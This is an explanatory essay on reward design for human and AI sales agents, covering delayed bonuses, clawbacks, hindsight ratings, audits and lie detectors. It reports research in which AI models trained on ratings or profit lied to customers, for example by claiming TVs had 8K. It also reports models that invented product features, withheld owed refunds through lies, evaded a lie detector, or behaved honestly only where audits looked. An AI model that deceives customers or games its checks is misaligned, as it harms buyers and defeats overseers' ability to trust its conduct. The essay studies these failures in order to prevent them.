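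In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) tested a delay and something like a clawback in a randomised experiment. They had loan officers from Indian banks judge real applications from small businesses, and they already knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session an officer judged six files, including one loan that had gone bad and one application that the lender had originally rejected.

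Some loan officers earned a bonus for every loan they approved, and others earned modest pay for good decisions. A third group had a strict plan that rewarded good loans and penalised bad ones. Compared with modest pay, the strict plan made officers 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan and raised profit per loan by about 3% of the size of a typical loan.

The researchers then paid some officers the same amounts 90 days later. In these sessions, officers had to spend their own allowance to open most sections of a file, so the number they bought was a direct measure of care. With immediate payment, officers on the strict plan bought about 1.2 more sections than officers on modest pay. With delayed payment, this extra care disappeared, and they bought about 0.5 fewer. The delay also weakened the effect of the volume bonus, which seems to have helped, since officers approved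 more profitable loans when that bonus came late.

In the clawback test, officers began the session with 200 rupees, about $4.50, and lost some or all of it if they made enough bad decisions. They studied the files a little more and were about three percentage points less likely to approve a loan, but neither difference was statistically significant. The risk of losing $4.50 may not affect an officer's behavior the way the risk of losing a year's bonus would, so this is weak evidence for or against clawbacks. The car dealers who had to return a bonus paid in advance also did badly, but their employer took the money back because they sold too little, not because they made bad sales.

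In the Indian experiment, the loans' outcomes were known from the start, so the delay gave the researchers no new information and measured only how much people dislike waiting. This matters for AI because a model has no living expenses, and a reward that arrives in March is worth as much in training as one that arrives in January.

### How long should the wait be?

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's *Only Time Will Tell* (2019) treats how long to delay a bonus as a trade-off. Waiting gives the employer better evidence about what the employee did, but employees would rather have the money now, so a later bonus has to be larger.

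Take a seller who earns a bonus only if the customer hasn't cancelled by year t. In the simplest version of the theory, the best t is the one that maximises

e^(−it) × (1 − e^(−dt))

Here d is how much faster customers cancel after a careless sale than after a careful one, and i is how much more heavily the seller discounts the future than the firm does. The first factor shrinks as waiting becomes more expensive, and the second grows as evidence accumulates. The best date is

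t = ln(1 + d/i) / d

If customers cancel at a rate of 40% a year after a careless sale and 10% after a careful one, d is 0.3. With an i of 0.1, the best time for the firm to pay the bonus is after about 4.6 years. Paying after one year would cost the firm about twice as much for the same amount of care, because a careless seller's customer is still 74% as likely as a careful seller's to remain at that point. For a more impatient seller, with an i of 0.3, the best time is after 2.3 years.

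For an AI model, i is zero, so the formula gives no best date. Waiting longer always helps because the firm never knows less after another year, but in practice the developer can't wait indefinitely.

Rules that force firms to delay pay have weaker theoretical support. British regulators require banks to hold back bonuses for three to seven years and allow clawbacks for seven to ten. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, argue that such rules can backfire because the bank's shareholders still set the rest of the contract. Shareholders who wanted traders to take large risks before the rules still want that afterwards, and they can change salaries and the size of bonuses to encourage it. In their model, a very long compulsory delay always makes the problem worse.

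Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's earlier *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2015) models a job closer to selling. The agent has to win customers and also be diligent, and carelessness may show up later as a cancelled pension or insurance policy. When winning customers is a large part of the job, the firm may pay an upfront bonus just for the sale. A compulsory delay then helps, because a firm that has to hold the bonus anyway does better to make it depend on how the sale turns out. When winning customers matters little, the delay only makes diligence more expensive, and the firm settles for less of it. Winning customers is usually a large part of sales jobs, so the model gives mild support for delaying bonuses in them.

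These predictions come from models of contracts, not from measurements. Still, the point about who writes the contract also applies to AI. A shop that has to subtract refunds from its agent's reward can immediately double the weight on orders.

### Loan officers who had to live with their customers

Better evidence comes from a Mexican microfinance bank that paid its loan officers both for bringing in borrowers and for keeping their loans in good order. The data cover 461 officers and about 130,000 loans over 14 months, according to Northwest Education's *Are Sales Incentives Really Worth the Profits to the Company?*

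Kim, Sudhir and colleagues (2019), in *When salespeople manage customer relationships*, found that loan officers knew things about their customers that the bank did not. Paying officers for acquisition led them to use this knowledge against the bank by signing up people who were likely to repay badly. Paying them for maintenance reduced this behaviour, because they knew a bad borrower would lower their own pay later. Without that restraint, the damage from bad borrowers would have outweighed the extra sales.

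This multi-period measure worked roughly as its supporters hope. Kim and colleagues applied a statistical model to the bank's records, so their finding is less secure than an experimental one. They also found that when the bank transferred officers, who could then no longer use what they knew about their customers, repayment worsened, but the bank gained more from better selection of new borrowers.

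How a firm combines the two scores also matters, because multiplying them penalizes neglect of either job more than averaging does. Suppose an officer reaches 120% of her acquisition target and 50% of her maintenance target. If the bank averages the scores, she gets 85%, the same as a colleague who reaches 85% on both. If the bank multiplies them, she gets 60% and the colleague gets 72%.

Kim, Sudhir and Uetake (2022), in *A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce*, estimated how multiplying the scores affected two groups of officers. "Hunters" were better at finding borrowers, and "farmers" were better at collecting payments. Multiplying the scores reduced the hunters' tendency to pick bad borrowers but lowered the farmers' performance.

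They also simulated a bank in which hunters only sell and farmers only collect. The bank did worse, because the harm from bad borrowers exceeded the gain from specialisation. This is compatible with Inderst and Ottaviani's model, which predicts better advice when one agent finds customers and another advises them, because their adviser can turn a customer away before the sale. A farmer has to collect from whoever the hunter signed up. A company that uses one AI agent to sell and another to handle complaints is set up like the simulated bank, so it should probably count complaints in the selling agent's score.

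### Windshields

Safelite, an American company that replaces car windows, switched its installers from hourly wages to pay per window in 1994 and 1995. Under the new system, they earned an average of about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) found that output per worker rose by 36%. A given installer fitted about 20% more windows than before, and the rest of the increase came largely from changes in who worked there. The published version (2000) reports a 44% increase in output per worker.

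Paying installers per window is as crude as paying salespeople per sale, and it can encourage rushed work. To discourage this, Safelite made installers redo faulty windshields on their own time and pay for the new glass before they could take more paid jobs. Under another system, Safelite assigned the repair to a randomly chosen installer in the same shop, who also wasn't paid for it, and coworkers put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs.

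Suppose the replacement glass costs the installer $80 and the repair takes time he could have spent on a $20 job. A fault then costs him $100. Hurrying to fit one extra window a day earns him an extra $20 a day, so it pays only if it causes fewer than one fault every five days.

The arrangement depends on the fact that a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon, the driver notices, and the company knows who fitted it. A false delivery date is similar, since the customer notices when the sofa doesn't arrive and the chat log records who promised the date. A misleading comparison of two pensions is different, because the customer may not find out for twenty years, if ever.

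Even with physical work, a charge for faults may fail to protect other aspects of quality. In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Silverman and Perekoppi studied technicians at a home-services company. Those paid by the job worked faster than those paid by the hour and had similar defect rates, but customers were less satisfied with them. A company can count the return visits caused by leaking pipes, but that count misses customers who are slightly annoyed because the technician didn't stop to explain the boiler.

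### Asking the customer after she knows

When a customer rates a chat as it ends, she hasn't received the television yet. Her rating therefore partly reflects what she expects, and her expectations depend on what the assistant told her.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the benefit the customer expects, given what she believes after the conversation. Hindsight value is the expected benefit of her decision, given an estimate of the facts that doesn't depend on the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value by making her believe that a television has a feature it lacks, but the hindsight value rises only if she makes a better decision.

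Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop to see whether this matters in training. Each customer chose among three versions of a product, such as a television, each with a price and eight features. The assistant could see the list of features, though some entries were unspecified. The customer had to ask the assistant about them.

A language model playing the customer talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy, and chose which of two such experiences it preferred. The researchers trained small open models on 10,000 of these comparisons. They also measured the customer's true utility but never used it to reward the assistant. This score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the purchase lacked the feature the customer needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

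As training went on, customers' immediate ratings rose while their true utility fell. By the end, most ratings for the Llama-2-7B model were five out of five, but average utility was −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase can score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they had asked for. In one conversation, the trained assistant told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, although none was listed as having it.

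The remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step between the customer's decision and her rating. Another model simulates what happens next, for example that she unpacks the television and finds it lacks 8K, and she rates the service with that knowledge. An assistant trained on these ratings told the customer who wanted 8K that none of the options had it. Average utility rose from −0.71 to 0.18.

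Because the outcome is simulated, the developer doesn't have to wait for deliveries. The simulation can also be fairly rough. When Liang and colleagues had the small assistant model simulate outcomes itself, less accurately, utility still reached 0.12. These errors add noise, but the assistant can't exploit them by persuading the customer to be more optimistic, since the simulation doesn't depend on what it told her.

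They then tested two versions of a slightly newer small model, Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants on 200 people. One was trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight ratings. Each person received a shopping requirement, chose questions to ask, read answers the assistant had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy. After giving a first rating, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

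| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row is worrying for anyone who uses satisfaction scores. People rated the two assistants almost identically until they learned what they had bought, so a company comparing end-of-chat ratings would have had no reason to prefer the truthful one.

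Training on immediate ratings also hurt performance outside shopping. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on shop conversations, but after training on immediate ratings, its score on a general test of recognising made-up answers to questions fell from 57% to 50%. The version trained on hindsight ratings scored 58%.

These results call for caution. The models, which Meta released in 2023 and 2024, are far smaller than those companies now deploy. The training ratings came from a simulated customer, and the people in the study were shopping to meet someone else's requirements. The simulation also needs accurate facts. If a shop's records wrongly described a television as 8K, the shop would train its assistant to repeat the mistake.

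Hindsight can be incomplete too. Suppose a shopper pays $1,850 for a television with the feature she needs when a $1,000 one also has it. Her true utility is only 0.54, but in the study she would learn only that her purchase met the requirement, so she might well give the assistant five out of five.

### Writing the reward down

A developer who has real sales data can build the later losses into the reward directly:

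R = M − Σ δᵗ(Fₜ + Kₜ + Lₜ), summed from t = 1 to T

M is the margin on the day of the sale. In month t, Fₜ is the cost of refunds, Kₜ is the cost of complaints, and Lₜ is the margin lost from customers who would have renewed after an honest sale but didn't. The discount factor δ is slightly below one, so later losses count for less. T is the last month included in the score. Estimating Lₜ requires guessing what customers would have done after an honest sale, so a shop may prefer to leave it out and add the margin on actual renewals instead.

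Suppose a sale has a $100 margin, but a refund in the third month costs the shop $150. If δ is 0.99, the refund counts for about $146, and the reward is about −$46. If δ is 0.8, the refund counts for only about $77, and the bad sale earns a reward of about $23. If T is two months, the refund doesn't count, and the reward is the full $100. A steep discount or an early cut-off can therefore make a multi-period reward almost the same as a deal count.

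The same thing happens in the example of the shop with 100 prospects, where eight of the 26 people who bought after an overstated pitch wanted refunds. If only four of those refunds arrive before the shop calculates the score, the overstated pitch is worth $2,000, against $1,850 for the accurate one, and training still favours overstatement. If six arrive in time, the overstated pitch is worth $1,700, and training favours accuracy.

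That comparison assumes the accurate pitch's single refund always arrives in time to be counted. If the same proportion of refunds is late for both pitches, the score has to include at least 57% of them before the accurate pitch comes out ahead. With refunds spread evenly over 90 days, that requires a window of about 52 days. With a 30-day window, the overstated pitch would score $2,200 and the accurate one $1,950.

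If a shop can't wait 52 days but knows that half of all refunds arrive in time to be counted, it can deduct $300 from the agent's score for each of those refunds instead of $150. The accurate pitch then scores $1,850 on average and the overstated one $1,400, the same as if the shop had waited for every refund. A human salesperson might refuse such terms, but a developer can set any penalty for an agent.

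This adjustment fails if misled customers are slower to complain than others. They may well be, since a vacuum cleaner's weak battery takes longer to notice than its wrong colour. If only two of the eight refunds arrive in time, the overstated pitch scores $2,000 even at $300 a refund, and is ahead again.

### Slow, tangled and invisible losses

When developers wait for real outcomes, the feedback they get describes an outdated model. If a developer retrains an agent every month on 12-month renewals, each renewal reflects the behavior of a model about a dozen versions old. Andon Labs was testing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 by September, so a company that always moved to the newest model would never have a full year of results for any one model.

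It can also be hard to tell which action caused a loss. Cole and colleagues note that banks struggle to separate defaults due to bad decisions from those due to a bad economy, and *Only Time Will Tell* includes a case in which loans default together for the same reason. In a shop, a strike at the delivery company would make even an honest agent's customers cancel. The shop can account for this by randomly assigning customers to two versions of the agent in the same month and comparing the results, because the strike would affect both.

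Even then, small effects are hard to detect. In the 100-prospect example, the overstated pitch raises the refund rate from 5% to 31%, which would stand out within a few dozen sales. A subtler exaggeration might raise it only to 6%, and the shop would need roughly 8,000 sales with the exaggeration and as many without it to detect that reliably. A refund also usually counts against the whole conversation, so training discourages the 20 accurate messages along with the false one.

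Developers can avoid waiting for the long-term result by using an early sign of it, such as repeat visits in the first month. *Only Time Will Tell* gives an example of how this can go wrong. An employee can choose a short-term approach that succeeds half the time in every period, or a long-term one whose chance of success in period t is 1 − ρᵗ, which starts low and rises. The employer wants the long-term approach.

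If ρ is 0.9 and each period is a month, the long-term approach has a 10% chance of success in the first month and 19% in the second, and it overtakes the short-term approach only in month seven. Over a full year it produces about 5.5 successes, compared with six for the short-term approach, so a company that counted successes for 12 months would reward the wrong one. Early success here is evidence that the employee did *not* do what the employer wanted. Under the theory, the solution is to base the reward on late results, which means the company must again wait for them.

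A longer measurement window catches delayed losses, but not harm that never reduces the seller's recorded profit. A hotel guest who booked because of a false "Only 2 rooms left" message, and never discovers it was false, has no reason to complain even a year later. In the vending simulations, a year-long profit score seems to have missed harm too, because customers who didn't get their refunds kept buying.

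### Keeping customers by making it hard to leave

Retention seems a safer target than sales only if customers are free to leave and benefit from staying. Under those conditions, a customer who stays has presumably found the product worth having.

*Loan Officers Impede Graduation* describes an experiment with 243 microfinance loan officers, who could endorse successful borrowers for a "graduation" loan. When the researchers changed the officers' pay, the officers endorsed more people. The newly endorsed borrowers repaid better than those endorsed earlier, and their businesses grew more, which suggests that officers had been holding back some of their best customers. An officer whose pay depends on the borrowers in her own portfolio would have a reason to keep the best ones there.

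In a much larger case, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and had knowingly made it difficult for them to cancel. Amazon reportedly called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. According to International Business Times UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*, customers had to get through several screens, decline special offers and confirm their decision more than once.

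Amazon and the FTC settled on the fourth day of the trial, which began on 22 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers, and it must explain enrolment and cancellation clearly. Amazon says it and its executives "have always followed the law", PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* reports. Some customers who joined through certain web pages get automatic refunds. Amazon must also let over 30 million others file claims for different problems, including difficulty cancelling.

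The allegations concern how Amazon designed its pages. They don't establish that a retention target was the reason, but they do show what such a target would reward. Suppose 1,000 subscribers try to leave a service that costs $15 a month, and 200 give up halfway and stay for another three months. The company collects an extra $9,000 and reports 200 more customers retained. Someone who never knew she had subscribed looks even better on this measure, because she pays every month and doesn't complain.

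The multi-period reward counts these payments as renewals, so the longer window, which was supposed to reveal hidden costs, instead adds one to the agent's score. An AI agent that handles cancellations could quickly learn to make cancelling hard if its reward were the share of callers still paying 90 days later. A company could test for this by giving a random group of customers a cancel button that works on the first click. If many more of them leave than other customers do, the retention figure was mostly measuring how hard it was to cancel.

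## Do audits and independent checks reduce the problem?

A hotel guest who books because of a false "Only 2 rooms left" message may never complain, so scoring the agent later won't necessarily capture her loss. But anyone who compares the message with that day's bookings can see that it was false. An audited measure is a score that depends on a check like this by someone other than the agent.

### When a false claim stops paying

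An audit can change the agent's incentive even if it covers only a few conversations. A false claim stops paying when

a × d × P > g

Here a is the chance that somebody checks the conversation, d is the chance that the check detects the false claim, P is the penalty, and g is what the agent gains by making the claim.

In the example of the shop with 100 prospects, overstating the product brings six more sales. That adds $600 of counted margin, or $6 per conversation. If the shop checks 5% of conversations and detects every overstatement in them, the penalty for each one it catches must exceed $120 to outweigh that gain. If it detects only half of them, the penalty must exceed $240.

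Cancelling the credit for the sale wouldn't be enough for a shop that checks only 5% of overstated pitches. An overstated pitch earns $26 on average and an accurate one $20, so a shop that only cancels credit would have to catch more than 23% of overstated pitches to make them less profitable than accurate ones.

The same condition helps explain why Wells Fargo's investigators didn't stop staff from cheating. Staff could lose their jobs for missing a target as well as for cheating, so the penalty for cheating was hardly larger than the gain.

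### Auditors in Gujarat

Audits also fail when the auditor has a reason to overlook violations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there with high pollution potential must choose and pay an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

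The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a different audit system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

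Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. False passes were 80% less likely under the new system. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

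Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Repeating some of the readings, for example, has little effect if an auditor known for leniency still gets more business.

AI vendors that judge their own agents' cases and bill for them have even more control over the result than the plants did. Buyers could copy the Gujarat system by jointly paying for reviewers whom vendors don't choose and having someone else recheck a sample of the reviewers' work.

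Companies that sell by phone sometimes use a simpler check, in which someone other than the salesperson calls the customer to confirm the sale. The call can reveal an account the customer never agreed to open. It is less useful against a false claim she still believes, because she will confirm that the salesperson explained everything. To catch such a claim, the caller would have to ask what the salesperson told her and compare her answer with the facts. The caller also needs a phone number the salesperson can't change, as Wells Fargo's falsified survey contacts showed. Emission readings are easier to repeat than sales conversations, so we can't infer from the Gujarat result how much such calls would reduce misselling.

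### Checking an AI agent's claims

An AI agent is in one way easier to audit than a salesperson, because the shop can keep every word it writes. A checker, usually another language model, can compare each factual claim in a transcript with the shop's records from that time. For example, it can flag "Ships in 3 days" if the records gave four to six weeks. Nobody can check a statement like "You'll love it." The records may neither support nor contradict a claim like "Most of our customers choose the blue one," so the developer has to decide whether to count it as false.

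When a checker catches a false claim, the developer can subtract a fixed penalty or withhold the whole reward. With a fixed penalty, the agent still gains from lying whenever the expected increase in reward exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the reward equals the margin on each sale, the penalty is $50, and the checker catches 90% of false claims. Each false claim then reduces the reward by $45 on average. If it also makes a sale six percentage points more likely, it adds an average of $6 on a product with a $100 margin and $60 on one with a $1,000 margin. The agent would learn to lie only about high-margin products.

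Withholding the reward avoids this, because the agent loses more on a larger sale. But the agent has nothing to lose by lying when an honest pitch would fail anyway. Suppose a product doesn't suit a customer, so an honest pitch has a 1% chance of success and a false one has a 20% chance. With a $100 margin, the honest pitch is worth $1 on average. The checker misses one false pitch in ten, so the false pitch is worth $2. Withholding therefore deters false claims least with the customers they are most likely to hurt.

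Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by giving their buyer the lowest possible reward whenever it exceeded its budget, and the buyer learned to comply within the first few rounds of training. A harsh penalty suits this rule because a program can compare an offer with a budget without error. A checker that reads sales talk will make mistakes, so a harsh penalty would also punish some honest replies.

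Penalties can also teach an agent to do too little. A sales agent penalized for false claims about delivery could avoid them by no longer answering questions about delivery. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, turned written security policies into a program that checks an agent's actions. A policy might, for example, let a banking assistant send money only to someone the account holder has named. Yu used the program's verdicts to train a small Qwen model that faced prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The share of test runs with a violation fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the model completed slightly more tasks overall. But in one training run, its success rate on travel tasks that required changing something, rather than only looking it up, fell from 64.3% to zero.

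### Adding honesty to the reward

Training on profit without such a term can make negotiators less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model drove harder bargains and deceived more after training that rewarded its own gains, even though the training also penalised it for moving far from its original behaviour. The paper concludes that developers will need honesty constraints or something similar before they deploy such negotiators.

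Fliggy, Alibaba's travel business, has put an agent with this kind of constraint to work. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained it to contact hotel managers and persuade them to adjust their room prices without promising too much or inventing facts. The main part of the reward, M, came from a model trained on people's preferences between replies. An AI judge scored the agent's manner and whether it followed the sales procedure, and a set of simple rules checked figures and forbidden phrases. When M is positive, the total reward is

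R = M × (1 + E/100)

where E is the judge's score plus the rules' score, kept between −100 and 100.

If M is 0.8 and E is −50, the reward is 0.4. At E = −100 it is zero, so breaking a rule can cancel the reward for a persuasive reply but can't make it negative. Because E is a sum, the agent can also offset a broken rule with good manners. If a forbidden promise subtracts 60 points and a warm, well-organised reply adds 60, the two cancel out and the reward is unchanged.

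In a live test on 9,653 conversations, the agent reached agreement on 25.3% of price requests, compared with 19.3% for Fliggy's older dialogue system. So a company can include such checks in training and still get a more successful negotiator. The test doesn't show that the checks made the agent more honest, because Zeng and colleagues don't report a rate of false promises, and the older system differed in much more than its reward.

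*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests whether customer-service agents lie when they know a customer is owed something, such as a refund to her card, but have private instructions to avoid paying it. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model what the customer is owed, and they count lies only when it answers correctly, to rule out ignorance of what she is owed. Of 18 models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under these instructions, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the conversations.

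The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in several ways. Training it on conversations in which the customer got what she was owed reduced lying from 51% to 40%. Training it on conversations in which an AI judge had found no lie reduced lying only from 47% to 45%. One possible reason is that an agent that pays the refund no longer needs to invent a policy against refunds, while an agent that still tries to keep the money can benefit from any lie the judge misses. The experiments were small, though, and the two methods produced different numbers of training examples.

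A shop can apply the first method only if it knows what each customer is owed. Online marketplaces usually know much less about the products other companies sell through them. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where AI sellers write their own product listings and the platform sees only complaints. When the sellers were under pressure to beat their rivals, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though their instructions told them to be honest.

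Yang and colleagues simulated a platform that lowers a seller's star rating, and therefore its sales, when complaints rise. In their simulation, about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. Honest sellers lost 9% of their sales when the platform penalised every complaint, and none when it ignored complaints up to a rate of 7.5%. The platform also penalised highly rated sellers more severely, on the assumption that buyers check trusted sellers less. The simulated customers in the refund study fit that assumption. Wary customers caught 72% of the lies told by the models that lied most, while trusting customers caught 32%.

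The penalty alone hardly changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when the program also added a note, after their rating fell, telling them to reconsider their behavior. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of false features fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. These were prompted agents, so a lower rating could affect them only if they noticed it and worked out the cause. In training, a penalty changes the model's weights whether or not the model identifies the cause.

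### When half the flags are wrong

Most sales pitches are probably honest, which makes the dishonest ones hard to count. Suppose 2.5% of pitches are false, close to the rate El and Zou measured for Llama using a judge, and suppose a judge catches 90% of the false pitches and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. Out of 1,000 pitches, the judge would flag an average of 22.5 of the 25 false ones and 19.5 of the 975 honest ones, so only about 54% of its flags would be correct.

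The same judge looks much better where lies are common and much worse where they are rare:

| Share of messages that are false | Flags per 10,000 messages | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2,400 | 94% |
| 2.5% | 420 | 54% |
| 0.15% | 213 | 6% |

The last row uses the rate of unsupported claims that auditors found in Javo's messages. Developers often test a judge on samples that contain many lies, so its accuracy there is a poor guide to how often its flags would be right in an ordinary shop. In the refund study, people rejected 9.3% of the lies that GPT-5.1 reported and 2.4% of those that Claude Haiku 4.5 reported. Both figures would be much higher if nearly every conversation were honest.

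A small test can't establish that a judge rarely flags honest pitches by mistake. El and Zou's judge flagged none of the ten honest pitches in their check, but a judge that wrongly flags a fifth of honest pitches would get the same result about one time in nine. To be fairly sure the false-flag rate is below 2%, they would have needed to test about 150 honest pitches with none flagged.

Wrong flags also make improvement look smaller than it is. If the share of false pitches halves from 2.5% to 1.25%, the share of flagged pitches falls only from 4.2% to 3.1%. A shop that knows its judge's error rates can correct for this. It can also have a person reread the flagged pitches, which number 42 in every 1,000 at the original rate.

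Random errors by the judge matter less in training than in reporting. With 5% of conversations checked, deterring overstatement takes a penalty of about $136 per flag with this judge, compared with $133 if it never flagged an honest pitch. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the judge often flags true but surprising claims, such as a 20-year guarantee on a mattress, the agent will learn not to mention the guarantee.

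### Learning to pass the check

So far we have assumed that the judge's chance of catching a false claim is fixed. It can fall during training as the model learns which kinds of false claims the judge misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied this with a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. They assigned a truthful answer a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, a lie is worth

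2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d

on average. Lying should therefore stop paying once the detector catches more than a third of lies, provided that d stays the same.

In some runs it evidently didn't stay high enough, and the trained models gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. Other runs produced honest models. Honesty was more likely when the detector started out more accurate, and when training kept the model close to an honest original. It was also more likely when the model learned from a fixed set of answers, because it had fewer chances to discover a lie that worked than if it tried out new answers. Staying close to the original can't be enough by itself, since the negotiators in *Used Car Salesbots?* became less honest despite a similar constraint.

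An agent can also pass by being honest only where someone is likely to look. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) points out that a violation affects training only if somebody notices it, so an agent that is always honest and one that is honest only under scrutiny can earn the same reward. If a shop audits only orders above $500, training puts no pressure on the agent to be honest about a $40 lamp. The Gujarat plants had a similar opportunity, because they knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their pollution controls that day. A shop can keep the agent from predicting which conversations will be checked by choosing them at random after they have ended, but this doesn't catch false claims that the checker can't recognise.

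For the same reason, a developer should keep some audits out of training. If the same judge supplies the reward and grades the finished agent, a good grade may mean only that the agent has learned what the judge overlooks. The refund study has this weakness in the part that trained on the judge's verdicts, because GPT-5.1 both chose the training examples and graded the result. Yu also measured violations with the program used in training, but separately measured the share of attacks that succeeded, which the main training method never used. That share fell from 12.4% to 0.5%.

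A separate audit stays a fair test only if the developer doesn't keep retraining the agent until the result improves. After 20 attempts, the version with the best audit result may just be the one whose false claims the audit misses most often.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) proposes a way to check, before training, whether a reward that a program can calculate will encourage unsupported claims. The experiments used small models on programming, grade-school mathematics, and an artificial task, so it is still unclear whether the method works for open-ended conversations such as sales.

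### What the agent leaves out

A checker that verifies each claim in a transcript will miss anything the agent leaves out, such as the six-week wait for a sofa. Such omissions may be common. In the refund study's wider analysis of lies, the agent left out something important in 88% of the lies about security deposits and 86% of those about vehicle recalls. Most of these lies also included an invented policy, which a checker could catch, but an agent trained against that checker might stop inventing policies and still leave out important facts.

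A checker can detect omissions only if it knows what the agent should have told the customer. For example, a shop could require its agent to give the delivery date to anyone who mentions a deadline. But it would need many such rules, and they would still miss unusual cases.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception by looking at the listener's beliefs. In one of their four tasks, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. After each message, a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house's features, and the score measures how far those beliefs are from the truth. If the house has no garage but the buyer assumes it does, and the seller keeps quiet, the score still counts her false belief. This measure agreed with people's judgments of deception more closely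 than the other measures the researchers tested, including a count of false statements.

Abdulhai and colleagues then added a penalty for deception when training a model in conversation. Its deception was 77.6% lower than that of other instruction-trained models. Because the comparison is with other models, some of the difference may have existed before this training. The method also depends on a language model's estimate of what a buyer believes, and a seller could learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

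### The cost of checking and the cost of waiting

AI judges are cheap. In the refund study, GPT-5.1 cost about one cent per conversation. At that price, checking all of the roughly 31,000 negotiations Liu and colleagues used to train their buyer would have cost about $300. When a developer can check every training conversation, the penalty can also be small. If the checks catch the overstated pitch 90% of the time, any penalty above $6.67 would deter it.

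Human review costs more. If a judge flags 4.2% of 100,000 conversations and an employee spends five minutes on each flag, the shop pays for 350 hours of work. Keeping the product records accurate may cost even more, although the shop needs good records anyway.

Waiting for refunds requires no judge, and the shop already counts them. The drawback is the delay, about 52 days in the example where refunds arrived evenly over 90 days. During that time the agent keeps making the same false claim to new customers, whereas an audit could find the claim the same afternoon it was made.

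Counting refunds is usually enough when customers notice the fault themselves, such as a sofa in the wrong colour, but the hotel needs audits. A company selling pensions or insurance needs to audit conversations and also track refunds and cancellations. Waiting for customers to cancel is too slow on its own, but an audit can find every statement in the conversation true even when the customer can't afford the policy. A later cancellation may be the first sign of that problem.

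Each method can also expose faults in the other. If an agent passes its audits but refunds are rising, the checker is probably missing something, or the shop's records are wrong.
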